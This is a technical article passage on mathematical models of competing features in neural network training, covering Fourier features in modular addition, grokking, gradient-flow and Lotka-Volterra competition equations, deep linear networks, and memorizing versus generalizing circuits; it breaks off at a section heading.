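# Mathematical Models of Competing Features in Neural Network Training

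## Modular addition, Fourier features and delayed generalization

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to the correct answers on a set of examples. As it trains, the network acquires features, which are quantities that its inner layers compute from the input and its later layers use. Many tasks can be solved with any of several features. The random initial weights contain a faint trace of each one, and these traces grow side by side for a time, but often only a few remain at the end of training. Researchers have described this process with differential equations, some of them similar to the Lotka-Volterra equations that ecologists use for interacting species. Most of these models concern a single arithmetic problem, modular addition, because all of its candidate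 features can be listed before training starts.

### The task

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. For a prime number p, the network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must give the remainder of a + b after division by p, written (a + b) mod p. With p = 7, the pair (5, 4) has the sum 9, so the answer is 2. There are p² possible pairs, or 49 when p = 7.

The network receives each input number as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a 1 in the position for that number and 0 everywhere else. This encoding puts 5 no closer to 6 than to 1, so the network has to learn any order or arithmetic from the examples. The experimenter randomly selects a share of the p² pairs as the training set and keeps the rest as the test set. If p = 7 and the network trains on 20 of the 49 pairs, it could store the 20 answers like a lookup table. It would then get every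 training pair right but do little better than guessing on the other 29, except on pairs that swap the a and b of a training pair. A network that has learned the rule gets all 49 right.

Many networks first map each number t to an embedding, a vector of d adjustable values. Simpler networks feed the one-hot vectors directly to their neurons, which each apply a fixed nonlinear function to a weighted sum of their inputs. In both designs, the first layer contains lists of weights with one entry for each number from 0 to p − 1.

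### Fourier components of a weight vector

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites such a list θ as a constant plus cosine waves that run around the clock face:

$$\theta[j] = \alpha_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2} \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k j}{p} + \varphi_k\right).$$

The frequency k is the number of full waves in one trip around the clock, α_k is the magnitude of that wave and φ_k its phase, the angle by which it is shifted. To find them, one computes the complex number

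$$F_k = \sum_{j=0}^{p-1} \theta[j]\, e^{-2\pi i k j/p},$$

whose length times 2/p gives α_k and whose angle gives φ_k. The list stops at (p − 1)/2 because a wave of frequency p − k takes the same values at whole numbers as a wave of frequency k with the opposite phase. For p = 7 there are three frequencies, for p = 113 there are 56.

For p = 7, the weight vector cos(2π·2j/7) has magnitude 1 at frequency 2 and zero at the others. A vector with a 1 at j = 0 and zeros elsewhere has magnitude 2/7 at all three frequencies. A lookup table needs weights that single out individual numbers, and such weights spread over the whole spectrum, while a periodic pattern is concentrated at one frequency. Experimenters use this difference to tell lookup tables from periodic solutions inside one network.

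For embeddings, the same formula applies to each of the d coordinates, and F_k becomes a vector. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) call its squared length ‖F_k‖² the signal of frequency k. When training has shaped the component of frequency k into a clean pattern, that component places each number t at the point (cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p)) in some plane of embedding space, so the p numbers lie on a circle. They appear in their usual order when k = 1, and in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3 when k = 2 and p = 7.

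### How cosines add two numbers

On a circle, addition is rotation, and a trigonometric identity carries it out. Write w = 2πk/p. The network first needs the cosine and sine of w(a + b), which it can build from separate waves in a and b:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

and similarly for the sine. Then, for each candidate answer c, it forms

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

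This reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c = (a + b) mod p. The second step is an ordinary weighted sum, since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c. Only the first step requires multiplication, and a nonlinear neuron can supply it. Suppose a neuron has input weights cos(wj + φ) for both numbers and squares its total. The square contains the cross term

$$2\cos(wa+\varphi)\cos(wb+\varphi) = \cos(w(a+b)+2\varphi) + \cos(w(a-b)).$$

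The useful wave has twice the input phase φ, so the neuron's output weights must have phase 2φ for the peak to fall on the right answer. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, find this doubled phase in trained networks. A neuron's phase misalignment is the angle by which its output phase differs from 2φ.

For the pair (5, 4) with p = 7, the scores come out as follows.

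| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |

Any one column is enough to pick the right answer, but the best wrong candidate still scores 0.623. For a prime p, the gap between first and second place is 1 − cos(2π/p) for every frequency, and with p = 113 it shrinks to 0.0015. A network that relied on a single frequency would need very large weights to assign the right answer a high probability. Combining several frequencies gives a much larger gap, because different frequencies give high scores to different wrong candidates. With p = 113, frequency 14 gives a candidate that is off by 8 a score of 0.998, while frequency 35 gives the same candidate −0.990.

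The sum over all frequencies has a further property. The expression

$$\frac{1}{p} + \frac{2}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

equals 1 for the correct c and 0 for every other, so it is the training target itself. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, write the target in an equivalent complex form. Every frequency enters with the same weight. Over the full table of pairs the task gives no reason to prefer frequency 14 to frequency 15, and whatever singles out a few of them has to come from the initial weights, the choice of training pairs or the course of training.

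### The discovery of grokking

Interest in this small problem dates from *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), in which a group at OpenAI trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to fill in missing entries in tables of operations modulo 97 and operations on permutations. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. For nonzero numbers, this is the same problem as subtraction modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. Accuracy on the training pairs came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out pairs barely changed until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The loss on held-out pairs, a measure of error that also counts misplaced confidence, rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell.

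The group named this late generalization grokking. It typically occurred when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize. For one task, the composition of permutations of five objects, when the training set contained 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 percent. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves rose closer together. On some operations, the network never generalized within the time allowed, even when trained on 95 percent of the table.

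Power and colleagues also found that weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights during training, more than halved the number of examples the network needed compared with most other changes to the training procedure. When they plotted the output weights of networks that had learned modular addition, the numbers lay along a closed loop in steps of 8. This was an early observation of a circle, but the group did not yet connect it with a procedure for adding.

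### Inside a network that groks

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out that procedure from the weights of a trained network. They trained a one-layer transformer with 128-dimensional embeddings and 512 neurons on 30 percent of the 12,769 pairs for p = 113. Each training step, or epoch, used the whole training set. They used AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each weight's step, with learning rate 0.001 and weight decay 1. The network fitted its training pairs early and generalized after about 10,000 epochs.

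In a Fourier transform of the trained embeddings, only six of the 56 frequencies had appreciable size. The rest of the network made significant use of five of them, the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention and neuron layers combined the waves in a and b into waves in a + b, and the output weights applied the second identity above. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's raw scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a single frequency.

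Good fits of this kind can be misleading, so Nanda and colleagues also tested the network by deleting frequencies from its scores. Deleting any one key frequency raised the loss sharply, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 percent. The network therefore depended on the key frequencies, and the rest of the scores' content slightly worsened its performance.

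They then applied the same two deletions to copies of the network saved during training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain, and it measures how well the partly formed circles would perform without the rest of the network. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. This removal would barely affect a lookup table, which spreads over all frequencies, so excluded loss rises only when the network has come to rely on its circles even for examples it had already fitted. The two curves divide the run into three phases.

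In the first phase, memorization, up to epoch 1,400, the training loss and the excluded loss fell together, so the network was fitting its examples without the frequencies it would use later. During circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the training and test losses stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose, the restricted loss began to fall and the total squared size of the weights declined. During cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the weights shrank more steeply as weight decay removed the remains of the memorized solution. The Fourier spectrum became much sparser, and the test loss finally dropped.

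The generalizing circuit therefore grew for thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped. The jump came when the memorizing circuit's output no longer overwhelmed that of the generalizing circuit. Which circuit weight decay favours depends on their efficiency, meaning the size of the output each produces for a given weight norm.

Both measures depend on the finished network, which Nanda and colleagues needed in order to know which frequencies to keep or delete. They also say that they could not predict when the transition would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of networks, describes working backward from the finished network as the usual way to evaluate such measures, and grokking as the case where it has worked most completely.

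In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) used a measure that does not require a list of the winning frequencies: the share of the neurons' total variation that depends only on the sum a + b, at any frequency. They trained 20 networks with p = 31 and chose a window of training to study, updates 4,500 to 12,000, before the runs began. Throughout the window, every network classified all its training pairs correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8 percent. Over the same updates, the measured share rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 and test accuracy rose from zero to above 90 percent. At intervals, they also fitted a new output layer to the neurons using only the training pairs. It reached 90 percent test accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did, so the features were good enough well before the network made good use of them.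 Their optimizer takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient is, which helps to keep the weights moving when the loss is flat, so the numbers do not carry over directly to ordinary gradient descent.

### Training as a differential equation

Models of such runs need a mathematical description of training. Gradient descent computes how the loss L changes with each weight and moves all weights θ a small distance downhill, by η times the gradient, where η is the learning rate. In the limit of very small steps this becomes a differential equation called gradient flow. With weight decay of strength λ it reads

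$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta) - \lambda\theta,$$

where t is the number of steps times η. A weight that receives no push from the loss decays as e^(−λt) and loses about 63 percent of its size in 1/(ηλ) steps. For the settings of Nanda and colleagues that makes 1,000 epochs, so their circuit formation phase lasted about eight such decay times. AdamW departs from gradient flow in its treatment of the gradient, and equations derived from the flow describe their network only approximately.

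The next quantity concerns how examples affect one another. A weight update made for one example also changes the outputs on others. To first order, the size of this effect for examples x and x′ is the product of their gradients,

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x'),$$

where f is the network's output. The matrix of all these numbers is the tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced. Let r be the residual error, the list of differences between targets and current outputs on the training examples. For a squared-error loss without weight decay, the chain rule gives

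$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -K r.$$

If K stays constant, the solution to this equation splits the error into independent patterns, the eigenvectors of K. Each pattern shrinks as e^(−Λt), where Λ is its eigenvalue, so a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue shrinks ten times as fast. Jacot and colleagues proved that K stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers, but it can change during training in networks of ordinary width.

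Training falls into two regimes, depending on whether the kernel K changes. In the kernel regime, also known as lazy training, K hardly changes, and the network only learns how to combine the features it had at the start. In the feature-learning regime, K changes along with the features. The initialization scale, the typical size of the random starting weights, strongly affects which regime occurs. When the weights or the outputs start large, a tiny relative change in the weights is enough to fit the data, so the features barely change. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) showed that a large scale factor on the output can put essentially any model with near-zero initial output into the kernel regime. For wide networks, *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) found that the boundary between the regimes depends on the output scale multiplied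 by the square root of the width.

Features can compete in the sense used here only when they can grow or die, which happens outside the kernel regime. A network can leave that regime during a single run, and Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that grokking is this transition. In their account, the network first fits the training data as well as its initial features allow, then slowly learns better ones. They lengthened the delay before generalization by scaling up the network's output and eliminated it by scaling the output down, including in the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues. A single small run in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) is consistent with this account. With p = 17 and starting weights five times the standard size, a two-layer network fitted its 158 training pairs near step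 400 and reached 90 percent test accuracy near step 10,500, and its gradients changed direction substantially between those steps.

Researchers disagree about how far weight decay is responsible for grokking. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in their network without weight decay, unless they replaced it with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) also attributes the delay to the size of the weights, and uses this explanation to induce grokking on images, language and molecules. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run, and Kumar and colleagues show a network that groks modular arithmetic without it while its weights grow, so weight decay is not a necessary cause in general. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) proposes that weight decay triggers or speeds up the move out of the kernel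 regime, which is consistent with all these runs.

### What a model of competition has to explain

The frequencies a network learns depend on its random seed. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed from the first only in their seeds. One ended with frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, another with 40, 44 and 53. Since the task is symmetric across frequencies, a mathematical model should be able to predict from the starting weights which frequencies a network will learn, or at least how likely each one is.

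The number of frequencies that survive training also varies. In those experiments, networks with weight decay kept two to five frequencies, and networks with dropout kept five to nine. He et al. trained 512 neurons on the full table for p = 23 and found that the network used all 11 frequencies but each neuron used only one. Frequencies may compete inside a neuron, across the whole network, or at both levels, and equations for one level need not hold at the other.

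The same residual error drives the growth of every feature, so a feature that grows early leaves less error to drive the others. A model should also predict whether the surviving frequencies grow together or one after another, and whether a frequency that falls behind can recover.

Timing is perhaps the hardest part to explain. Nanda and colleagues' five networks had all finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400. They had the same architecture, learning rate and weight decay, but they formed their circuits and generalized at different times.

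## The simplest equations for two features that share one error

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices, with no nonlinear step between them. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but its training follows nonlinear equations because the gradient for each matrix contains the other matrices. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved these equations for a network with one hidden layer, and most models of competing features start from their solution.

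### One mode at a time

They split the task into modes. A mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two occur together in the training data. In matrix terms, the modes and strengths come from the singular value decomposition of the correlation matrix between inputs and outputs. For each mode the network has a weight a from the input pattern to the hidden layer and a weight b from the hidden layer to the output pattern, so it reproduces the mode with strength u = ab. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and different modes use perpendicular directions in the hidden layer, then

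$$\frac{da}{dt} = b(s-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(s-ab),$$

in units of time that absorb the learning rate. Each weight's growth is proportional to the other weight. The difference a² − b² stays constant, and since small random weights start with both terms near zero, a = b is a reasonable approximation. The strength u then obeys

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u).$$

This is the logistic equation, which ecologists use for a population with limited food. A small u grows exponentially at rate 2s, then levels off as it approaches s, so a plot of u against time is an S-curve. The time u takes to go from u₀ to u₁ is

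$$t = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{u_1(s-u_0)}{u_0(s-u_1)}.$$

Starting from u₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 2 is half learned at time 1.90 and a mode of strength 1 at time 3.45. Stronger modes rise first, but they do not slow weaker ones, because each mode's equation contains only its own target and error.

This independence requires the modes' hidden-layer directions to start perpendicular. From an arbitrary start, the full equations also contain terms that push those directions apart. Saxe and colleagues simulated linear networks starting from small random weights, and networks with a saturating nonlinearity, on a task with 32 input patterns. They found that the S-curves approximated both reasonably well, but warned that the match for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task. Modes do compete when they outnumber the hidden units. The only stable outcome then keeps the strongest modes, as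 many as there are hidden units.

The optimizer also affects the order. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each gradient from a few examples. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) found that a six-layer linear network trained this way went through the same stages but took longer to learn each mode. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analysed spectral gradient descent, an idealized form of the Muon optimizer, which makes all unfinished modes grow at the same rate. The weakest mode then finishes first because it has the least distance to cover.

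### Two features, one target

Competition enters when two features can produce the same output. In modular addition, a lookup table and a set of circles can both raise the score of the correct answer on a training pair. Suppose the target is a single number s and the network's output is

$$f = \sum_i c_i w_i, \qquad w_i = a_i b_i,$$

where w_i is the strength of feature i and c_i is a fixed number that says how much output one unit of strength produces. With squared loss and weight decay, training minimizes

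$$L = \tfrac12 E^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (a_i^2+b_i^2), \qquad E = s - \sum_j c_j w_j.$$

Gradient flow gives da_i/dt = c_i b_i E − λa_i and the mirror-image equation for b_i. The product rule, with a_i = b_i, turns the pair into

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = 2w_i(c_i E - \lambda).$$

All features share the same residual error E, so growth in one slows all the others. A feature of strength w_i has squared weights that sum to 2w_i and contributes c_i w_i to the output, so its efficiency is proportional to c_i.

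Writing out E puts the system in the form

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = w_i\Big(r_i - \sum_j A_{ij}w_j\Big), \qquad r_i = 2(c_i s-\lambda), \qquad A_{ij} = 2c_i c_j.$$

These are the competitive Lotka-Volterra equations. In ecology, w_i is the size of a population, r_i is its growth rate when all populations are tiny, and A_ij is how much each unit of species j lowers the growth rate of species i. These equations inspired the model that Ding and colleagues fitted to the signals of competing frequencies.

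Lotka-Volterra systems with many species can cycle or behave chaotically, but this one cannot, because its interaction matrix is symmetric, meaning the two features slow each other by the same coefficient. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) shows that for any symmetric matrix, the quantity Σ r_i w_i − ½ Σ A_ij w_i w_j never decreases. Here that quantity equals s² − 2L, so the ecological result restates the fact that gradient flow lowers the loss.

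### Why weight decay leaves one survivor

Dividing the growth equation by c_i w_i gives the rate of change of (ln w_i)/c_i. Subtracting this rate for feature 2 from the rate for feature 1 makes E cancel:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{\ln w_1}{c_1}-\frac{\ln w_2}{c_2}\right) = 2\lambda\left(\frac{1}{c_2}-\frac{1}{c_1}\right).$$

Without weight decay, the right side is zero. Both features grow until E reaches zero, then stay at sizes that depend on their starting values. With weight decay and c₁ > c₂, the right side is a positive constant, so the difference on the left grows without limit. An output that starts below the target never exceeds it, so w₁ cannot grow without limit, and w₂ must therefore fall to zero. The same argument applies to every pair in a larger group, so only the feature with the largest c_i survives, provided that c_i s is greater than λ. Otherwise no feature survives.

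Ecologists call this outcome competitive exclusion. According to *Stochastic competitive exclusion leads to a cascade of species extinctions* (2016), Volterra first formulated it as a mathematical proposition in 1926. In *The competitive exclusion principle in stochastic environments*, Hening and Nguyen (2018) describe species whose growth rates rise linearly with the supply of a resource they consume. With one resource, their equations are the same as the feature equations, with the error as the resource, c_i as a measure of how well feature i uses it, and weight decay as the death rate. They cite a theorem that only the species that can survive on the lowest level of the resource persists. For a feature, that level is E = λ/c_i, the error at which growth exactly offsets decay. A feature with a larger c_i keeps growing at an error too small to sustain the other feature, and its growth reduces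 the error further.

Competitive exclusion requires the break-even levels to differ. *A new proof of the competitive exclusion principle in the chemostat* (2017), on microbes that share one nutrient in a tank, explicitly assumes this. Without weight decay (λ = 0), every feature has a break-even level of zero, so the assumption fails and features of unequal efficiency coexist. Features of equal efficiency coexist even with weight decay.

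### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, not published results. Let s = 1 and λ = 0.01. A memorizing feature has c = 1 and starts at w_m = 0.1, while a generalizing feature has c = 2 and starts at w_g = 0.000001. The memorizing feature starts 100,000 times larger, but the generalizing feature needs half the strength, and so half the squared weight, to produce the same output.

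For these values, the difference equation above integrates to

$$\frac{\sqrt{w_g}}{w_m} = 0.01\,e^{\lambda t},$$

which holds exactly at every moment. Together with the growth equations, it gives this history:

| Time | Output from memorizing feature | Output from generalizing feature | Error E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.000002 | 0.900 |
| 2.2 | 0.889 | 0.0002 | 0.111 |
| 100 | 0.989 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
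| 300 | 0.922 | 0.069 | 0.009 |
| 461 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.007 |
| 600 | 0.160 | 0.834 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.992 | 0.005 |

By time 2.2, the network has fitted about 90 percent of the target, almost entirely with the memorizing feature. The generalizing feature has grown about eightyfold by then, but it started so small that it still contributes almost nothing.

The error then settles near 0.01, the level at which the memorizing feature neither grows nor shrinks. At this error the generalizing feature still grows, at rate 2(2 × 0.01 − 0.01) = 0.02, and doubles about every 35 units of time. As it contributes more of the output, the error drops below 0.01 and the memorizing feature begins to shrink. The two contribute equally near time 460, about 200 times as long as the initial fit took. The total output changes by less than one percentage point between times 100 and 1,000, so the training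 error shows almost no sign of the shift between features.

At the moment of equal contributions, w_m is close to 1/2 and w_g close to 1/4, which makes √w_g/w_m close to 1. The exact relation then gives the delay:

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{w_m(0)}{\sqrt{w_g(0)}} = \frac{\ln 100}{\lambda} \approx \frac{4.6}{\lambda}.$$

Doubling the weight decay to 0.02 halves the delay to about 230. Reducing it to 0.001 lengthens the delay to about 4,600 but barely changes the time for the initial fit. The starting sizes matter much less because they enter through a logarithm. Starting the generalizing feature another hundred times smaller adds only 230 units of time at λ = 0.01. The gap in efficiency matters more. If the generalizing feature had c = 1.1 instead of 2, the difference on the left of the exclusion equation would change less than a fifth as fast.

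### A third layer of weights

In the equations so far, a feature's size does not affect its relative growth rate. Two features with the same c grow by the same percentage per unit of time, however unequal they are. An extra layer changes this. If each feature is a product of three equal weights, w_i = a_i³, the same derivation gives

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = 3w_i\left(c_i w_i^{1/3}E-\lambda\right).$$

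With one feature, c = 1 and no decay, this reduces to 3w^(4/3)(s − w), the equation that Saxe and colleagues obtained for a linear network with three weight matrices. The relative growth rate now contains the cube root of the feature's size, so a feature 1,000 times larger than another grows ten times as fast in relative terms. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the product of the other two weights, so a feature made of small weights has very small gradients.

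With three weight layers, a small initial lead therefore becomes a large one. Suppose two features with c = 1 start at 0.001 and 0.00073, with s = 1 and no decay. With two layers, their ratio stays at 1.37 to 1 throughout training. With three, they end near 0.90 and 0.10, a ratio of about 9 to 1. Any weight decay then eliminates the smaller feature, because decay keeps the error above zero and so the ratio keeps growing.

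The extra layer can also reverse the outcome of the memorizing and generalizing example. Once the memorizing feature has fitted the target, the error is near λ, and the generalizing feature can grow only if 2w_g^(1/3) is greater than 1, that is, if w_g exceeds 1/8. Starting from 0.000001, w_g never reaches 1/8 and decays to zero. The more efficient solution still has the lower loss, but gradient flow no longer reaches it from this start. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) reports a matching change in regularized deep linear networks, whose loss has one minimum with one hidden layer and several with two.

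### The neural race reduction

A feature can also gain its lead from how the network is connected. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies gated deep linear networks, in which gates turn parts of a linear network on or off for each input. A pathway is a route through the weight matrices from an input layer to an output layer. Each pathway is linear, but different inputs activate different pathways, so the network can compute nonlinear functions.

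Under alignment conditions like those of the 2013 network, every mode again reduces to a few numbers. If B_e is the strength of a mode in weight matrix e, then, in suitable units of time,

$$\frac{dB_e}{dt} = \sum_{p \ni e} B_{p\setminus e}\Big[S(p)-\sum_{j}B_j D(j,p)\Big].$$

The outer sum runs over all pathways p that pass through e, and B_{p∖e} is the product of the strengths in the other matrices along p. S(p) is the correlation between inputs and outputs on the examples that open p. The inner sum subtracts what every pathway j with the same endpoint already contributes, and D(j,p) measures how much the inputs to j and p overlap. The bracket corresponds to E. A matrix learns faster when the correlations along its pathways are stronger and when more pathways run through it.

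Saxe and colleagues worked out the second effect on a routing task with M groups of inputs and M groups of outputs, where the network must apply the same mapping from any input group to any output group. The network could give each of the M² combinations its own pathway or send them all through a common hidden layer. If P combinations share the hidden layer, the growth rate contains a factor of P/M² for the hidden matrix and √P/M² for the outer ones. With M = 10, these factors are 1 and 1/10 for the fully shared solution, but both are 1/100 for a dedicated pathway. The shared solution therefore removes the error before the dedicated pathways have grown much. The dedicated pathways then stop growing, but they don't shrink, because these equations contain no weight decay. These dynamics favor the fastest-growing feature, whereas in the two-feature model with decay the most efficient feature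 survives, which may be a different one.

A network with a shared pathway should handle combinations it never trained on. In simulations with M = 10, networks did so reliably once training covered about 40 percent of the combinations. Saxe and colleagues then built routing tasks from two standard image collections, using rotated images as inputs and permuted labels as outputs, with 10,000 combinations for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 1,600 for the photographs of CIFAR-10. Performance on untrained combinations again became nearly perfect at about 40 percent. This transfer appeared only with small starting weights. Networks with large starting weights entered the kernel regime, where they learned the trained combinations well but formed no shared representation. The image experiments tested this consequence of the race but did not test the growth curves. They also used gated linear networks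 whose gates the experimenters had fixed in advance.

Ordinary networks have to learn their own gates. A ReLU neuron, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, acts like a linear neuron with a gate that the weights control. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) studied which gates these neurons learn. Their first task had four examples, each with three input coordinates. Two coordinates were ±1, and their exclusive-or gave the answer. The third was ±Δ, and its sign alone gave the answer. A linear solution, with one pathway for each class, has correlation strength Δ/2. A nonlinear solution, with one pathway for each example, has strength √(2 + Δ²)/4. The two are equal at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82, which is where they found the crossover in learning speed. On both sides of this value, simulated ReLU networks with 128 hidden units closely followed the loss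 curve of the faster gated network. For values of Δ somewhat below 0.82, the ReLU networks learned the nonlinear solution even though a linear one would have worked.

The match is looser in deeper networks. When Jarvis and colleagues added a second hidden layer and trained 100 networks on a task with several contexts, the loss curves now varied between runs because the weights lined up with the modes of the data at different times. They also point out that every ReLU network has a gated equivalent, but that it explains little if it needs as many pathways as the network has neurons.

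### Competition among many neurons

The two-feature equations assume their features from the outset. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, derived a close relative from a nonlinear two-layer network with weights of standard starting size. Its target is a sum of r functions, each of which depends on the input along a single direction. The network first matches the average of the target, which nearly fixes the total squared size of its weights. From then on, weights in useful directions can grow only if others shrink. Let p measure the weight in useful directions and q the weight in irrelevant ones. Up to small errors, and with positive constants A, B and κ, they follow

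$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p\big(-\lambda+A(1-p-Bq)+\kappa(1-p)\big), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=q\big(-\lambda+A(1-p-Bq)\big).$$

The common terms cancel in the ratio, as E did before, and leave d ln(q/p)/dt = −κ(1 − p). The irrelevant weights therefore shrink relative to the relevant ones as long as p is below 1. Weight decay keeps p slightly below 1, so q falls exponentially at rate κλ/(A + κ). For Zhou and colleagues' illustrative values, A = 10, κ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the rate is about 0.009. Without decay, this relative decline slows as p approaches 1, and q falls only in proportion to 1/t. It still falls, unlike the losing feature in the two-feature model without decay, because p responds to a part of the error that q does not.

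The same pair of equations describes a later stage, in which neurons that point along one of the target directions displace neurons spread across several. The proof requires a small change to gradient flow for a short interval. Zhou and colleagues also ran ordinary gradient descent on a network with 250 neurons, 100 input dimensions and 20 target directions, and saw the same sequence of stages.

### The assumptions behind the two-feature model

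Balanced weights are the mildest assumption. With weight decay, the difference a² − b² shrinks as e^(−2λt), so an initial imbalance fades over roughly the same timescale as the delay. The imbalance can still change the early growth that determines which feature takes the lead.

Fixed values of c_i are a stronger assumption. In a real network, a feature's output per unit of weight changes while the feature forms, for example as a neuron reduces its phase misalignment. The gates of ReLU neurons can also change. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) applies linear theory to modular addition. It states that the theory carries over as long as each training example keeps the same set of neurons active, because the network is then a linear function of its input on those examples, apart from a constant.

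The model also doesn't explain why only a few frequencies survive in modular addition. The task's symmetry gives all frequencies the same efficiency, so with two weight layers the equations predict that their starting ratios never change. On the full table of pairs with squared loss, each frequency has its own part of the target, as the modes of the 2013 network do, so there is no shared error to compete for. Explaining the survival of only a few therefore requires another mechanism, such as the size-dependent growth that a third layer provides.

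Finally, the model has no separate training and test sets. "Memorizing" and "generalizing" are labels for c = 1 and c = 2, and the switch near time 460 counts as delayed generalization only if the first feature contributes nothing on unseen examples. The equations also don't explain why the generalizing feature should be more efficient. A lookup table has to store more answers as the training set grows, so its efficiency should depend on the amount of data. Varma and colleagues (2023) include this dependence in their simulation of two competing circuits.

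## A memorizing circuit against a generalizing circuit

Unlike a lookup table, a set of circles handles any number of pairs with the same weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind based an explanation of grokking on this difference in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). They treated a network as a mixture of two circuits, where a circuit is any internal mechanism that turns an input into a score for each possible answer. They first simulated the competition between the circuits with four adjustable numbers, then derived predictions about the amount of training data and tested them in transformers.

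### Two lookup tables with adjustable weights

Both circuits in the simulation are fixed tables that the experimenters write in advance. The generalizing table G gives the right answer a score of 1 on every pair and all other answers 0. The memorizing table M does the same on training pairs, but on each test pair it gives the 1 to a wrong answer. The network's score for answer y on input x is

$$f(x,y) = w_G\,G(x,y) + w_M\,M(x,y),$$

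where G(x, y) and M(x, y) are the entries of the two tables. Training changes only the weights w_G and w_M. On a training pair, the right answer scores w_G + w_M. On a test pair, the right answer scores w_G and one wrong answer scores w_M, so the network gets test pairs right when w_G is the larger of the two.

The simulation also needs a cost for each circuit, because weight decay acts on the size of the weights that would implement it. Let P be the weight norm that a circuit needs to produce a score of 1. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no constant terms, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. Scaling the output by w therefore takes weights w^(1/κ) times as large, so Varma and colleagues set the norm of a scaled circuit to w^(1/κ)P. A circuit with a lower P is more efficient. With p possible answers and weight decay of strength λ, the training loss is

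$$L = \ln\!\left(1+(p-1)e^{-(w_G+w_M)}\right) + \lambda\left(w_G^{2/\kappa}P_G^2 + w_M^{2/\kappa}P_M^2\right).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, which falls as the network assigns more probability to the right answer. On test pairs, the cross-entropy is

$$\ln\!\left(1+(p-2+e^{w_M})e^{-w_G}\right).$$

Varma and colleagues controlled how fast each circuit grows by making each weight a product of two subweights, w_G = w_{G1}w_{G2} and w_M = w_{M1}w_{M2}, an approach they took from earlier work on S-shaped learning curves. As in the two-feature model, each subweight grows in proportion to the other, so a small starting value means slow learning. The first subweight starts at 0 in both circuits, and the second starts at 1 for the memorizing circuit and 0.005 for the generalizing one. Weight decay acted on the factors themselves in the two-feature model, but here the penalty depends only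 on w and P, so the experimenters can set a circuit's learning speed and its penalty separately.

### One winner or a mixture

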